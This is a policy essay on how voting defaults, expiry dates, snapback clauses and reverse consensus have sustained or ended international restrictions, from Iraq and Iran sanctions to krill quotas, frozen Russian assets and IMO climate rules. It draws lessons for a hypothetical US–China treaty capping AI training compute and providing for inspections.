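This clause weakens the reverse veto without removing it. After 2048, one of the original 26 could refuse to ratify a change and remain under the ban, but it could no longer be sure that the others would remain too. A government that wanted to start mining could not trigger the exit alone, because 20 of the original states would first have to vote for the change. The United States had resisted a ban that any one country could prolong forever, and agreed to sign only after the negotiators added the exit.

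An AI treaty could use a similar design. For example, either power could keep a compute ceiling in place for the first ten years. After that, if an independent panel recommended a higher ceiling and one power refused it for three years, the other could withdraw from the treaty. The panel would have to replace the large majority in the Antarctic rule, since a council of two cannot form one.

Nobody has tested the Antarctic arrangement. No government has formally proposed lifting the ban, and in 2016 the consultative parties reaffirmed their commitment to it. The ban has cost very little, because mining under thick ice or in some of the world's stormiest seas would have been unprofitable anyway. The closest thing to a challenge has been Russian exploration. In 2020, the state geological company Rosgeo said its surveys pointed to about 70 billion tonnes of oil and gas in the seas around Antarctica.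 Russia describes the work as science, which the protocol permits, but the data would also be useful to an oil company.

### What would carry over to AI

Each of these restrictions lasted, but strong opposition led to smuggling and attacks on the Council's legitimacy over Iraq, and to objections and research permits over whaling. The Antarctic ban has faced little such resistance, probably because there is little profit in breaking it. Training larger AI models is profitable, so a compute ceiling would face more. MIRI's coalition draft would at least let each power veto the other's exceptions, so neither could exempt itself as Japan did over whaling. Secret training runs and withdrawal would then become more attractive.

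The three cases were chosen partly because they lasted, so they cannot show how long a standing restriction usually survives. Some restrictions end quickly. The Council first imposed an oil and arms embargo on Haiti in June 1993 and lifted its sanctions in October 1994, when the elected president returned to office. All five permanent members could accept that outcome, so none had a reason to use its reverse veto to keep the sanctions in place.

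The cases also do not isolate the effect of the default. American power helped sustain the embargo on Iraq, and public affection for whales helped sustain the whaling moratorium. Oregon's school budgets are better evidence of the default's effect because only the default changed there.

The three cases differ most from AI in who bore the restriction. Iraq had no veto over the embargo, Norway could exempt itself from the moratorium, and no country had an Antarctic mining industry to lose. A compute ceiling would restrict some of the most valuable companies in the United States and China, and the governments of those two countries would also hold the vetoes. None of the three cases shows whether a great power would tolerate a rival's reverse veto over an industry that important.

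## Restrictions that lapse unless the veto holders agree to renew them

The United States and Britain kept the embargo on Iraq in force by declining to end it. If the embargo had needed a vote to renew it each year, France, Russia or China could have ended it with a single veto. An expiring restriction favours the veto holder that would least mind losing it, because that government can ask for something in return for its consent at every renewal.

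### North Korea under three defaults

The UN's measures against North Korea allow an unusually close comparison because the same five governments held vetoes over new sanctions, existing sanctions and the panel that monitored them, but the default differed in each case.

Between 2006 and 2017, the Security Council responded to North Korea's nuclear and missile tests with sanctions resolutions that, among other things, ban it from exporting coal and cap its oil imports. The resolution of December 2017 added that if North Korea launched another long-range missile, the Council "will take action" to cut its oil supply further. North Korea launched one in March 2022, and the United States proposed a lower cap. The Council had to vote on the proposal because the 2017 resolution did not lower the cap automatically. On 26 May, 13 members voted in favour, but Russia and China vetoed it.

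Their vetoes could not end the existing sanctions, which have no end date. In 2019, the two governments circulated a draft that would have lifted some of them, but the United States opposed it and they never put it to a vote. *In Hindsight*, published by Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council, uses the term "pocket veto" for a threatened veto that keeps a draft from reaching a vote. Such cases leave few written records, so counts of vetoes miss them.

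The UN panel of experts that investigated breaches of the sanctions on North Korea, and reported on them twice a year, needed its mandate renewed every year. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal and China abstained, so the panel ended on 30 April. International Crisis Group attributes the veto partly to Russia's wish to avoid criticism for using North Korean weapons in Ukraine.

That same month, Russia had proposed giving the sanctions themselves an end date, but the United States and its allies rejected the proposal. They lost the panel, but accepting the proposal would have let Russia end the sanctions too by vetoing their renewal.

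In October 2024, 11 countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up a Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to do similar work, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The team published its second report a year later and presented it at an open briefing in January 2026. No veto can end the team because it works outside the UN, but it therefore has no UN mandate, and neither Russia nor China takes part. North Korea calls the team's activities "illegal", according to Daily Maverick's *North Korea condemns multilateral sanction monitoring activity, KCNA says*.

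The sanctions on Mali, by contrast, had an end date of their own. When Russia alone vetoed their renewal in August 2023, both the sanctions and the panel monitoring them ended.

An AI treaty would repeat the North Korean pattern if its compute ceiling had no end date but its inspectors needed a new mandate every year. A single veto could then end all inspections, so the inspectors' mandate should last as long as the ceiling.

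An end date also gives some power to governments without a veto. A Council resolution needs nine votes, so seven abstentions are enough to stop a renewal. In 2024, the renewals of the arms embargo on South Sudan and the sanctions on Libya each received exactly nine votes.

### A catch limit that stayed and a rule that lapsed

Krill are small, shrimp-like animals that whales, seals and penguins eat. Companies also catch them to make fish feed and dietary supplements. The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR) regulates this fishing. Its 27 members include the United States, China, Russia and the EU. They decide all matters of substance by consensus, so every member has a veto.

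Until 2024, the Commission had two main limits on krill fishing in the south-west Atlantic, where the fishery operates. The first caps the total catch at 620,000 tonnes a year. Officially, the members consider 5.61 million tonnes a safe catch for the region, but the lower limit applies until they agree how to divide the larger amount among smaller areas. They have never agreed, so the lower limit remains in force.

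The second limit, Conservation Measure 51-07, spread the catch out. From 2009, it capped the catch near the Antarctic Peninsula at 25% of the 620,000 tonnes, around the South Orkney Islands at 45%, around South Georgia at 45% and around the South Sandwich Islands at 15%. The shares add up to 130%, so the fleets had some choice about where to fish. But once they had caught 155,000 tonnes near the Peninsula, they had to move elsewhere, which left more krill for the penguins and whales that feed there.

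Measure 51-07 had an end date because the members meant to replace it with a more precise system. They extended it several times while they worked on that system. In October 2024, they agreed on neither a replacement nor another extension, so the measure lapsed at the end of the fishing season on 30 November.

The following season, the fleets could catch the full 620,000 tonnes wherever they liked. They had caught about 500,000 tonnes the year before. In 2025, they reached the overall limit for the first time, and the fishery closed at the start of August, four months early. *Record Krill Catch Prompts Early End to Fishing Season in Antarctica* (Tomassoni, 2025) describes growing concern about the strain on whales and penguins. The fleets reached the limit again on 12 August 2026, according to *The krill crisis* (Walters, 2026).

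The lapse probably contributed to the record catch, because boats no longer had to leave the Peninsula when the area's share of the catch ran out. It can't be the whole explanation, since catches had been rising for years. The overall limit survived because any member could block an increase, but the rule on spreading the catch had to be extended to stay in force, and any member could block that too.

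The lapse also changed what each side could offer the other. Negotiators had been discussing a package that would allow larger catches near the Peninsula and create a marine protected area there. Fishing countries no longer need a deal to catch more than 155,000 tonnes near the Peninsula, so they have less reason to accept a protected area. But the overall limit now stops their boats from fishing for part of the year, and they can raise it only with the consent of the countries that want the protected area.

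This has not been enough to produce a deal. In October 2026, the Commission met for two weeks in Hobart but did not agree on any new protected areas or krill rules (Heilprin, *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute*, 2026). Campaigners cited the meeting's "momentum" as grounds for hope in 2027 (Eco News, *The Tide Is Turning*, 2026), but they have an interest in sounding hopeful after ten years without a new protected area.

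The last protected area the members agreed on, in the Ross Sea in 2016, will expire in 2052. They accepted a 35-year term to reach consensus, so any one member will be able to end the protection by refusing to renew it.

### Hungary and the frozen Russian assets

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union froze about €210 billion belonging to Russia's central bank. Most of it is at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and investors. The freeze would lapse every six months unless all 27 member states renewed it, so any one of them could have released the money by voting no.

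Hungary, whose prime minister Viktor Orbán opposed much of the EU's policy on Russia, used its veto to bargain. Orbán threatened to block the January 2025 renewal of sanctions on Russia unless Ukraine let Russian gas flow through its pipelines again, as Gavin, Vinocur and colleagues (2025) reported in *Hungary backs down in EU Russia sanctions standoff*. Hungary gave way days before the deadline in return for a non-binding EU statement on energy security.

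In March, a separate EU sanctions list of more than 2,400 people and companies came up for renewal. Hungary vetoed the renewal three times in one week and demanded that the EU take certain people off the list, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *EU renews sanctions on Russia after being held to ransom* (2025). Hungary agreed the day before the sanctions would have expired, after the other governments had removed several names, including the businessman Vladimir Rashevsky.

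This is hold-out bargaining, in which a government that might otherwise agree withholds its consent to get a concession from the others. The concession need not have anything to do with the restriction. According to International Crisis Group, Russia privately threatened in 2023 to veto sanctions on Al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group in Somalia, unless Britain removed a brief mention of Eritrea from the text. The same wording had appeared every year since 2009, but Eritrea had begun to side with Russia in UN votes on Ukraine.

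### What a hold-out can demand

Suppose a compute ceiling needs renewal every year. State B values another year of it at 10, while State A, which has more companies waiting to train large models, values it at 2. Both would rather renew it than lose it, and either can compensate the other with trade concessions or money.

The most that A can demand is 10, because B would rather lose the ceiling than pay more. B can demand at most 2. If they split the total gain of 12 equally, each ends up with 6, so B pays A 4. In general, if the ceiling is worth *a* to A and *b* to B, an equal split has B pay

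(*b* − *a*) / 2,

and they renew the ceiling as long as *a* + *b* is above zero. A government therefore gets more for its consent if it cares less about the restriction, which gives it a reason to pretend not to care.

Now suppose that A dislikes the ceiling, so that *a* is −2. The two states still gain 8 between them by renewing it, and B pays A 6 to agree. If the ceiling had no end date, B could keep it without paying A, because A would offer at most 2 to remove it and B would want at least 10.

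The ceiling survives under both defaults, and only the payment differs. Economists call this result the Coase theorem, after Ronald Coase. If governments could bargain without cost, knew each other's preferences and kept their promises, the default would affect who pays but not whether the restriction lasts. Since governments can't reliably do any of these things, some negotiations fail even when both sides would gain from a deal, and the default then applies.

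More frequent renewals create more chances for the ceiling to lapse. If each vote has an independent 5% chance of failing, a ceiling that needs renewal every six months has a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of surviving ten votes over five years. With yearly votes, the chance is 77%. The real risk would vary from vote to vote, and governments might fight harder over a longer renewal because more is at stake. If each renewal lasts five years, a hold-out has fewer opportunities to bargain but can ask for more each time.

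Hungary received far less than this kind of calculation would suggest with €210 billion at stake. Its threat was not very credible, since Hungary depended on the other members for money and goodwill. The others also had an alternative in January 2025, when they considered a Belgian decree from the Second World War that would let the king block transfers of the assets (Fortune, 2025). A fallback like this weakens a hold-out even if nobody uses it, because the others have less to lose if the vote fails.

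An American or Chinese threat to let a compute ceiling lapse would be more credible. Neither country depends on the other as Hungary depends on the EU, and both have companies that would profit from larger models.

### How the EU removed the renewal vote

In December 2025, the EU changed the default. Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) prohibits any transfer of the assets to Russia's central bank and has no end date. It is based on Article 122 of one of the EU's founding treaties, which covers economic emergencies and requires only a qualified majority, normally at least 15 of the 27 member states representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The stated justification for using this article is that Russia would spend the money on its war and on sabotage in Europe, which would damage the EU's economy.

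The prohibition is supposed to end once Russia has stopped the war, has paid Ukraine enough reparations to rebuild and no longer poses a serious risk to the EU's economy. Even then, it ends only if the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes an amendment and a qualified majority of governments approves it. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) points out that the assets will stay frozen even if the EU's other economic sanctions on Russia end.

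Hungary can no longer release the money alone. No single government can keep the assets frozen against a qualified majority either, so the change did not create a reverse veto. The restriction now continues without renewal, and whether it lasts depends on the Commission and a large minority of governments instead of on each member state.

Orbán called the step unlawful. Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta said it should not become a precedent for avoiding unanimity in foreign policy, according to Kreilinger's *Article 122 TFEU* (2025). Some lawyers also object. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the freeze is still mainly a matter of foreign policy and goes beyond what Article 122 allows. The Russian central bank has asked an EU court to annul the regulation, according to Global Sanctions' *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing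 its assets* (2026). Kreilinger expects that a court would probably keep the regulation's effects in place even if it found the legal basis inappropriate.

Kreilinger also warned that Hungary might retaliate by vetoing other decisions that need unanimity. The EU has nevertheless renewed its wider economic sanctions. In June 2026, it extended them until 31 July 2027, the first time it had renewed them for 12 months instead of the usual six, according to RBC-Ukraine's *EU extends Russia sanctions for full year in unprecedented move* (2026). Each renewal still needs every government's consent, but a hold-out now has half as many opportunities to block one.

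The assets were still frozen in November 2026, and governments still disagreed about whether to use them for Ukraine. The EU's ambassador in Kyiv said that including them in talks on the next long-term budget "would make the discussion impossible" (Shandra, 2026, *EU ambassador says Russia's frozen assets will stay off the table*). The Commission proposed lending Ukraine another €45 billion instead. Its first yearly review of the freeze is due by 31 December.

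The EU could change the default without Hungary's consent because its treaties included another procedure with a different voting rule. An AI agency run by the United States and China would probably have no such alternative, since both would want to keep their vetoes.

### The WTO moratorium on digital duties

In 1998, the members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as software downloads and streamed films. They usually renewed this moratorium every two years. The WTO decides by consensus, so any of its 166 members could block a renewal.

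Before the WTO's conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, the United States proposed making the moratorium permanent. India wanted to let it expire, according to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, and Brazil wanted to keep it temporary. The last proposal would have extended it to 31 December 2030. Brazil and Turkey blocked this, according to USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), which gives the American account. The moratorium lapsed at the end of March.

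DW reports that Brazil was willing to accept four more years, only nine months less than the last proposal, and that it objected in protest over a separate dispute about agriculture. That would make this another case of hold-out bargaining. *MC14* (Kanth, 2026) reports that many countries instead blamed the United States for insisting on a permanent or very long moratorium. Both explanations could be true. A permanent moratorium would have removed Brazil's leverage, so the length of the extension mattered to both governments for reasons beyond digital trade.

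Turkey's refusal was enough by itself to block renewal, and Turkey may have cared less about a lapse. If Brazil had been the only government to object, this would be a clear example of governments losing a restriction that they all preferred to having none.

Poor organisation also played a part. The conference's chair said the members had run out of time. In September, the Cameroonian government pointed out that most ministers leave these conferences after about two days, before the members take their decisions (Trade β Blog, *The WTO conference was worse than we expected*, 2026). When a restriction expires unless members renew it, a badly planned meeting can end it just as a veto can.

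The lapse has changed little so far. IISD's *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (2026) considers immediate duties unlikely because they would be difficult to collect. The United States and 22 other members have pledged not to impose any. Members may restore the moratorium, as they did two years after it lapsed in 1999. They had not done so by October, when a meeting of the WTO's General Council ended without a decision, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

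A lapsed compute ceiling could do more damage in the same time. A government needs new laws and a way to measure downloads before it can tax them, but a developer with enough chips could start a large training run the day after the ceiling expired. If the governments restored the ceiling six months later, the new model would already exist.

### Whether end dates produce reviews

The usual argument for an end date is that it makes governments reconsider a restriction instead of leaving it in place out of habit. The EU's renewal of sanctions in March 2025 provides some support for this. While Hungary was holding out, the governments took three dead people off the sanctions list and removed Rashevsky because the legal case was weak, according to Euronews (2025). They might not have corrected these entries so soon without a deadline.

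The WTO's record is less encouraging. Digital Watch's *WTO Ministerial* reports that Brazil wanted a shorter extension with a review, reasonably enough, because AI and 3D printing could change what countries trade electronically. But in 28 years of renewals, the members never settled whether the moratorium covers the content of a download or only its transmission. An end date forces governments to decide whether to continue a rule, but they can do so without examining it. The krill measure's deadlines also failed to produce the promised better system.

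Governments can also require reviews of a restriction without giving it an end date. The EU's freeze now works this way, and International Crisis Group found that five of 14 UN sanctions regimes had benchmarks for judging whether to ease or change them. However, a government that wants to keep the restriction can ignore such a review, as the United States and Britain did during the 60-day reviews of the embargo on Iraq.

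The krill limits suggest a compromise for an AI treaty, in which a looser ceiling would replace one that expired. The members could set a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP that would rise to 10²⁶ after three years unless they renewed it. A government that wanted larger models could still threaten to block renewal, but blocking it would only raise the ceiling tenfold. A government that wanted stricter limits would have to argue for the lower ceiling again every three years, but if it lost, the 10²⁶ ceiling would still apply.

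## Decisions that take effect unless they are blocked

An expiring restriction ends if the members do nothing. Under some treaties, by contrast, a new decision takes effect unless its opponents act to stop it. How much this weakens a veto depends on how many objections are needed to block the decision.

Under a silence procedure, a single objection before the deadline stops a proposal, so each member keeps a full veto. The UN General Assembly normally decides by majority vote, but in March 2020, when the pandemic kept delegates from meeting, it adopted a silence procedure that gave each of its 193 members a veto. Within days, the United States, Britain and others blocked a Russian draft that called for an end to unilateral sanctions.

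Reverse consensus is a much bigger change. A decision passes unless every member agrees to reject it, so one supporter is enough to pass it. In an agency with two members, either state could pass a proposal over the other's objection, whereas under a silence procedure that objection would block it.

### Trade rulings and the missing judges

Since 1995, the World Trade Organization has settled disputes by reverse consensus, which means that a panel's ruling takes effect unless all members, including the government that won, agree to reject it. No winner has ever agreed, so no ruling has been rejected this way. The same rule covers the creation of a panel and permission to retaliate against a government that ignores a ruling. Before 1995, a ruling took effect only if all members accepted it, and losing governments sometimes refused.

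A government that loses before a panel can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has seven seats with four-year terms. Three members hear each case. Appointments need ordinary consensus, so any government can block one. The United States blocked the reappointment of one member in 2016 and has blocked all appointments since 2017. It complained that the Appellate Body took too long and created obligations that governments had never accepted. The terms of two of the last three members ended on 10 December 2019, leaving too few to hear new appeals.

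This also disabled the automatic rule. The members cannot adopt a panel's ruling while an appeal is pending, and an appeal to a body without judges stays pending indefinitely. The losing party can therefore block a ruling by appealing, as it could by veto before reverse consensus. Trade lawyers call this "appealing into the void". Indonesia did it in December 2022, after losing a case the EU had brought against its ban on exporting nickel ore. The United States did it the following month, after panels ruled against its tariffs on steel and aluminium.

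Some losing governments have accepted rulings anyway. Others, including China and the EU but not the United States, have agreed since 2020 to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators. About 130 members support a proposal to start filling the vacancies, but the United States has blocked it more than 90 times.

An AI agency could make the same mistake by letting its inspectors' findings take effect automatically but requiring both powers to agree on who the inspectors are. One remedy is to let officials stay in their posts until the members choose successors. A veto holder could then keep an incumbent it liked in office for years, but the agency would go on working.

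### Reversing the question on Iran

In 2015, Iran agreed with the five permanent members of the Security Council, Germany and the EU to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The Council endorsed the deal unanimously, as the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) records.

If Iran later broke the deal, Russia or China could veto new sanctions. Galbraith explains that the negotiators therefore insisted on a snapback, a clause that would let any one participating state bring the old sanctions back. The snapback is a trigger termination, like the one that ended the arms embargo on the former Yugoslavia, but an individual government can activate it. Galbraith believes that no earlier Council resolution had given individual states this power.

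The process has four steps:

1. A government that thinks another is breaking the deal first uses the deal's own dispute procedure, which takes up to 35 days unless the participants agree to extend it.
2. If the government is still dissatisfied, it notifies the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance". No other government has to agree.
3. The Council has 30 days from the notification to vote on a resolution that would continue the relief. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president has to, according to a draft resolution reproduced by the Jewish Virtual Library.
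4. If the Council does not adopt such a resolution, six earlier sanctions resolutions apply again after the thirtieth day. The government that complained can stop this by withdrawing its notification in time.

The clause works by changing the question on which the Council votes.

| Question before the Council | If the resolution fails | Who can make it fail alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Should sanctions return?** | Relief continues | Any permanent member, such as Russia or China |
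| **Should relief continue?** | Sanctions return | Any permanent member, such as the United States, Britain or France |

The five permanent members have the same veto in both rows, but it helps Iran's allies in the first and Iran's critics in the second. Germany could start the process but had no veto, so it would have needed either an ally's veto or a resolution that fell short of nine votes.

Galbraith notes that drafters can adjust which governments may use such a clause, what they must believe or show, and how long the process takes. She thinks the Iran resolution gives barely enough protection against arbitrary use, and recommends a higher threshold in most future cases, for example by requiring two permanent members to trigger the clause. In an AI agency run by two rivals, that requirement would defeat the clause's purpose, because the state accused of a violation would have to help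 trigger it.

Unless someone used the snapback first, it would expire with Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025, and the old sanctions would be gone for good.

### The American attempt of 2020

The United States left the deal in May 2018. In 2020, it proposed that the Council extend a UN ban on arms sales to and from Iran, which was due to expire that October. The Council rejected the proposal, and the United States then tried to trigger the snapback in August, as the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026) describes.

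Nearly all the other Council members replied that a country that had left the deal could no longer use the clause. The United States argued that Resolution 2231 named it as a participant, and that leaving the deal, a non-binding political arrangement, could not change a right the resolution had granted (United Nations, 2020). This reading was defensible, but it would let a state abandon its own commitments under a deal and still punish others for breaking theirs.

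The Council's president declined to propose the resolution required by the third step. The United States announced in September that the sanctions had returned anyway, since the clause takes effect if the Council adopts nothing. The sanctions stayed off because almost all other governments treated them as still lifted, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021. The Council made no decision on the matter, although a document from Iran's Foreign Ministry later described it as having "confirmed" that the United States lacked standing.

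A treaty can avoid this particular argument by stating whether a member that leaves keeps its right to trigger a snapback.

### The snapback of 2025

Britain, France and Germany, which had not left the deal, triggered the clause on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before it would expire. France said that Iran had stockpiled far more enriched uranium than the deal allowed and had restricted inspectors' access. Britain said it had offered Iran more time in exchange for cooperation with inspectors, action on the stockpile and serious negotiations, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*.

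This time the president, South Korea, proposed the resolution. On 19 September, four members (Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan) voted to continue the relief, nine voted against and two abstained. The resolution was five votes short, so it would have failed even if no member had held a veto. Russia and China then proposed a six-month extension to allow more time for talks. UNifeed's *UN / IRAN SANCTIONS VOTE* (2025) reports that this also failed on 26 September, by 4 votes to 9 with two abstentions. The earlier resolutions applied again from 28 September, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran*.

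Russia and China do not accept this. Russia's ambassador argued that the three European governments had broken their own commitments and skipped the dispute procedure, according to Mishra's *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*. The three had invoked that procedure in January 2020, and the two sides disagree about whether that was enough. China mostly blamed the United States, whose withdrawal had deprived Iran of much of the promised economic benefit. That is a fair complaint about the history of the deal but a weaker legal objection, because the clause depends only on what the complaining government believes. Russia now maintains that Resolution 2231 expired on schedule in October 2025 and that the Council has finished with the issue, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).

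The snapback also revived a Council committee to oversee the sanctions and a panel of experts to investigate violations. Appointments to the panel need consensus, as Nichols (2026) explains in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, and the Council never approved the experts the Secretary-General proposed. The panel therefore existed for a year without members, much like the Appellate Body. In September 2026, Russia and China also opposed a push to reactivate the committee, as Massoud (2026) reported in *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*.

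The panel's mandate needed renewal by 26 September 2026. On 17 September, 11 members voted to renew it, Pakistan and Somalia abstained, and Russia and China vetoed the renewal. The sanctions remain in force without a panel. The Associated Press article *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) mentions one possible substitute, a monitoring team outside the UN like the one for North Korea.

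The snapback restored a legal duty, but it did not secure the cooperation of two of the countries that mattered most. The EU and Britain did bring back their own sanctions within days, though both wanted the measures and could have imposed many of them without the UN. The snapback also did not get inspectors back to the uranium. Associated Press reports that since the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025, inspectors have been unable to verify what happened to about 440 kilograms that Iran had enriched close to weapons grade. By September 2026, a new war in Iran had lasted more than six months, so it is hard to separate the failure of the clause from the effects of the fighting.

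The dispute over the snapback can't be the only reason for Russia's obstruction. Russia had already ended the panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, even though the Council had adopted those sanctions by ordinary votes, with Russia's support. A contested trigger mainly gives unwilling governments a legal argument for refusing to cooperate.

In an AI treaty, a snapback could make governments more willing to loosen a restriction. Suppose the United States and China raise a compute ceiling from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, and either can restore the old ceiling on 30 days' notice. The stricter state risks less by agreeing because it won't need its rival's consent to go back. But a company might finish training a larger model within the 30 days. The rival would also have to enforce the lower ceiling on its own companies while disputing that the trigger was valid. At that point, inspectors already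 at work would be more useful than a right to appoint some.

### Inspections that only a large majority can stop

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand a challenge inspection of a site in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead without approval unless the 41-member Executive Council of the organisation that enforces the convention votes within 12 hours to stop it. At least three quarters of all Council members, or 31, must find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision.

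The treaty that bans nuclear tests has a different default. An inspection would go ahead only if at least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members voted for it within 96 hours. During the negotiations in 1996, the United States wanted inspections to go ahead unless the council stopped them, while China wanted them to need a two-thirds majority. The threshold of 30 was a compromise. China might well take a similar position on inspections of data centres.

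The two rules treat abstentions in opposite ways. If the accuser and the accused both sit on the chemical weapons council, 39 members can vote, and nine abstentions guarantee that the inspection goes ahead. On the nuclear test council, 22 abstentions would be enough to block one. Governments that don't want to offend either side often abstain, so this difference between the rules could matter more than the size of the majority each one requires.

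| Rule | If the council does nothing | To change that result |
|---|---|---|
| **Chemical weapons** | The inspection goes ahead | 31 of 41 members vote to stop it |
| **Nuclear tests** | No inspection | 30 of 51 members vote to approve it |
| **Two-member AI council, ordinary consensus** | No inspection | Both powers approve it |
| **Two-member AI council, reverse consensus** | The inspection goes ahead | Both powers agree to stop it |

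Neither treaty shows how well its rule works. The nuclear test ban has never come into force because it still needs ratification by nine of the 44 states it names, including the United States and China. The chemical weapons treaty has been in force for almost three decades, but no member has requested a challenge inspection.

The possibility of an inspection may deter violations, but that can't fully explain why governments have not requested challenge inspections. Several governments accused Syria of keeping chemical weapons after it joined in 2013, and inspectors later blamed its air force for attacks, yet nobody requested a challenge inspection there. Britain did not request one in Russia after the Salisbury poisoning of 2018 either. It asked the organisation to confirm which nerve agent the attackers had used, which did not require access to Russian territory.

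A government that demands an inspection takes several risks. It may have to reveal how it learned about the site. The accused state can delay access for up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country, and can shroud sensitive equipment. If the inspectors then find nothing, the accuser looks foolish and the accused looks innocent. The accused might also demand an inspection in return. A default in favour of inspection removes the need to win a vote, but all of these risks can still deter a government from asking.

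In a council of two, reverse consensus would let each power inspect the other whenever it liked, because the accuser would never vote to block its own request. This would fix a weakness in MIRI's coalition draft, which lets the accused veto an inspection, but it would also invite harassment and commercial spying. An annual limit on requests would contain the harassment. Regular visits to randomly chosen data centres would have the further advantage of not requiring an accusation.

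### What silence means at the International Maritime Organization

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, changed its default rule for amendments because governments were slow to file paperwork. In its early treaties, an amendment took effect only after a share of the members, usually two thirds, had formally accepted it. Members adopted amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea six times between 1966 and 1973. None received enough acceptances to take effect, according to IMO's *Conventions*.

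Newer treaties use tacit acceptance, under which an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough members object. The rules for air pollution from ships, which have 108 states as parties, work this way. According to the IMO, two thirds of the parties voting must first adopt an amendment. It then counts as accepted after at least ten months unless a third of the parties, or parties whose fleets make up half the world's tonnage, object. It comes into force six months later and binds every party that has not formally objected.

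In April 2025, an IMO committee approved the Net-Zero Framework, which would set a standard for ships' fuel emissions and charge ships that exceeded it. Adoption was planned for that October. The United States called the framework a global carbon tax and threatened its supporters with port fees, visa restrictions and tariffs. Wittels (2025), in *Washington Moves to Weaken IMO Climate Plan with Last-Minute Rule Change*, reported that the United States also proposed during the October meeting that the framework should need explicit acceptance, which meant governments would have to opt in after the vote.

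According to a summary from LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's ship registry, explicit acceptance requires two thirds of the parties, with half the world's tonnage. That means 72 of the 108 parties would have to accept, so 37 could stop the framework by doing nothing. Under tacit acceptance, almost the same number, 36, could stop it, but they would have to file objections.

Suppose that 90% of the parties favour an amendment and 10% oppose it, but only 60% of each group send in a form on time. Explicit acceptance would produce about 58 acceptances, and the amendment would fail. Tacit acceptance would produce six or seven objections, and the amendment would pass easily. (This ignores tonnage, which gives extra weight to a few countries. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of the world fleet.)

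The members never voted on the change to explicit acceptance. They were close to doing so when Saudi Arabia called for a vote to adjourn, according to *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) by BIMCO, a shipping industry association. DNV's *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year* reports that the adjournment passed by 57 votes to 49. Adjourning needed only a simple majority, whereas adopting the Net-Zero Framework would have needed two thirds. BIMCO, which wanted to keep tacit acceptance, warned that explicit acceptance could have left ships facing requirements dated before the rules came into force.

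The delay grew in December 2026, when the committee met in London until 4 December but neither reconvened the adoption session nor adopted the framework. Members instead agreed on an outline for a new text, which they will negotiate in April. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes the outline as weaker, partly because companies could invest in clean shipping projects, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into a common fund. The rules would start in 2029 at the earliest, with the first compliance period in 2030, as MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026) also reports.

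The IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to force a vote by arguing that a divided membership would struggle with the later work on guidelines and verification (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). The Iranian sanctions give his argument some support, since they became binding without agreement and then lacked a working panel. But waiting for unity also gives opponents something close to a veto, which the treaty doesn't grant them. Carbon Brief reports that most parties, including China and the EU, still supported the original framework.

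Tacit acceptance applies only after adoption, and the opponents stopped the process before then, so the dispute doesn't show whether the framework would have survived the objection period. It does show that a government can see a default as important enough to fight over, and that a default that has worked for 50 years on technical amendments may not survive its first use on something expensive. An agency that updated its compute ceiling by tacit acceptance could expect a similar fight over the first update that cost American or Chinese companies a lot of money.

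### The delay to the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, but many of its duties start later. Those for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers, were due to start on 2 August 2026. They would require developers to manage risks, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. The default was restrictive, because the duties would begin then unless the EU changed the law.

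Changing the date required a proposal from the European Commission, a majority in the European Parliament and a qualified majority of governments in the Council of the EU. Parliament or the Council could have kept the date by refusing to agree. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a delay, mainly because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance weren't ready. Technology companies had also lobbied for a delay.

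In May 2026, Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone the duties until 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery. The Commission had wanted the duties to start once the standards were ready, and by those dates at the latest. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, which left the Commission less control over the timing. The delay didn't affect the separate duties that have applied to general-purpose models, including the most capable ones, since August 2025.

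In the spatial model, the August 2026 date lay outside the gridlock range. Each institution could block a delay, but both preferred a later start, so their vetoes did not protect the original date. Opponents of the delay, including many civil society groups, had no veto. The case also shows how a strict default can push negotiators towards a deal. If talks had failed, companies would have faced duties without the standards meant to explain them, which even members of Parliament who wanted only a short delay had reason to avoid.

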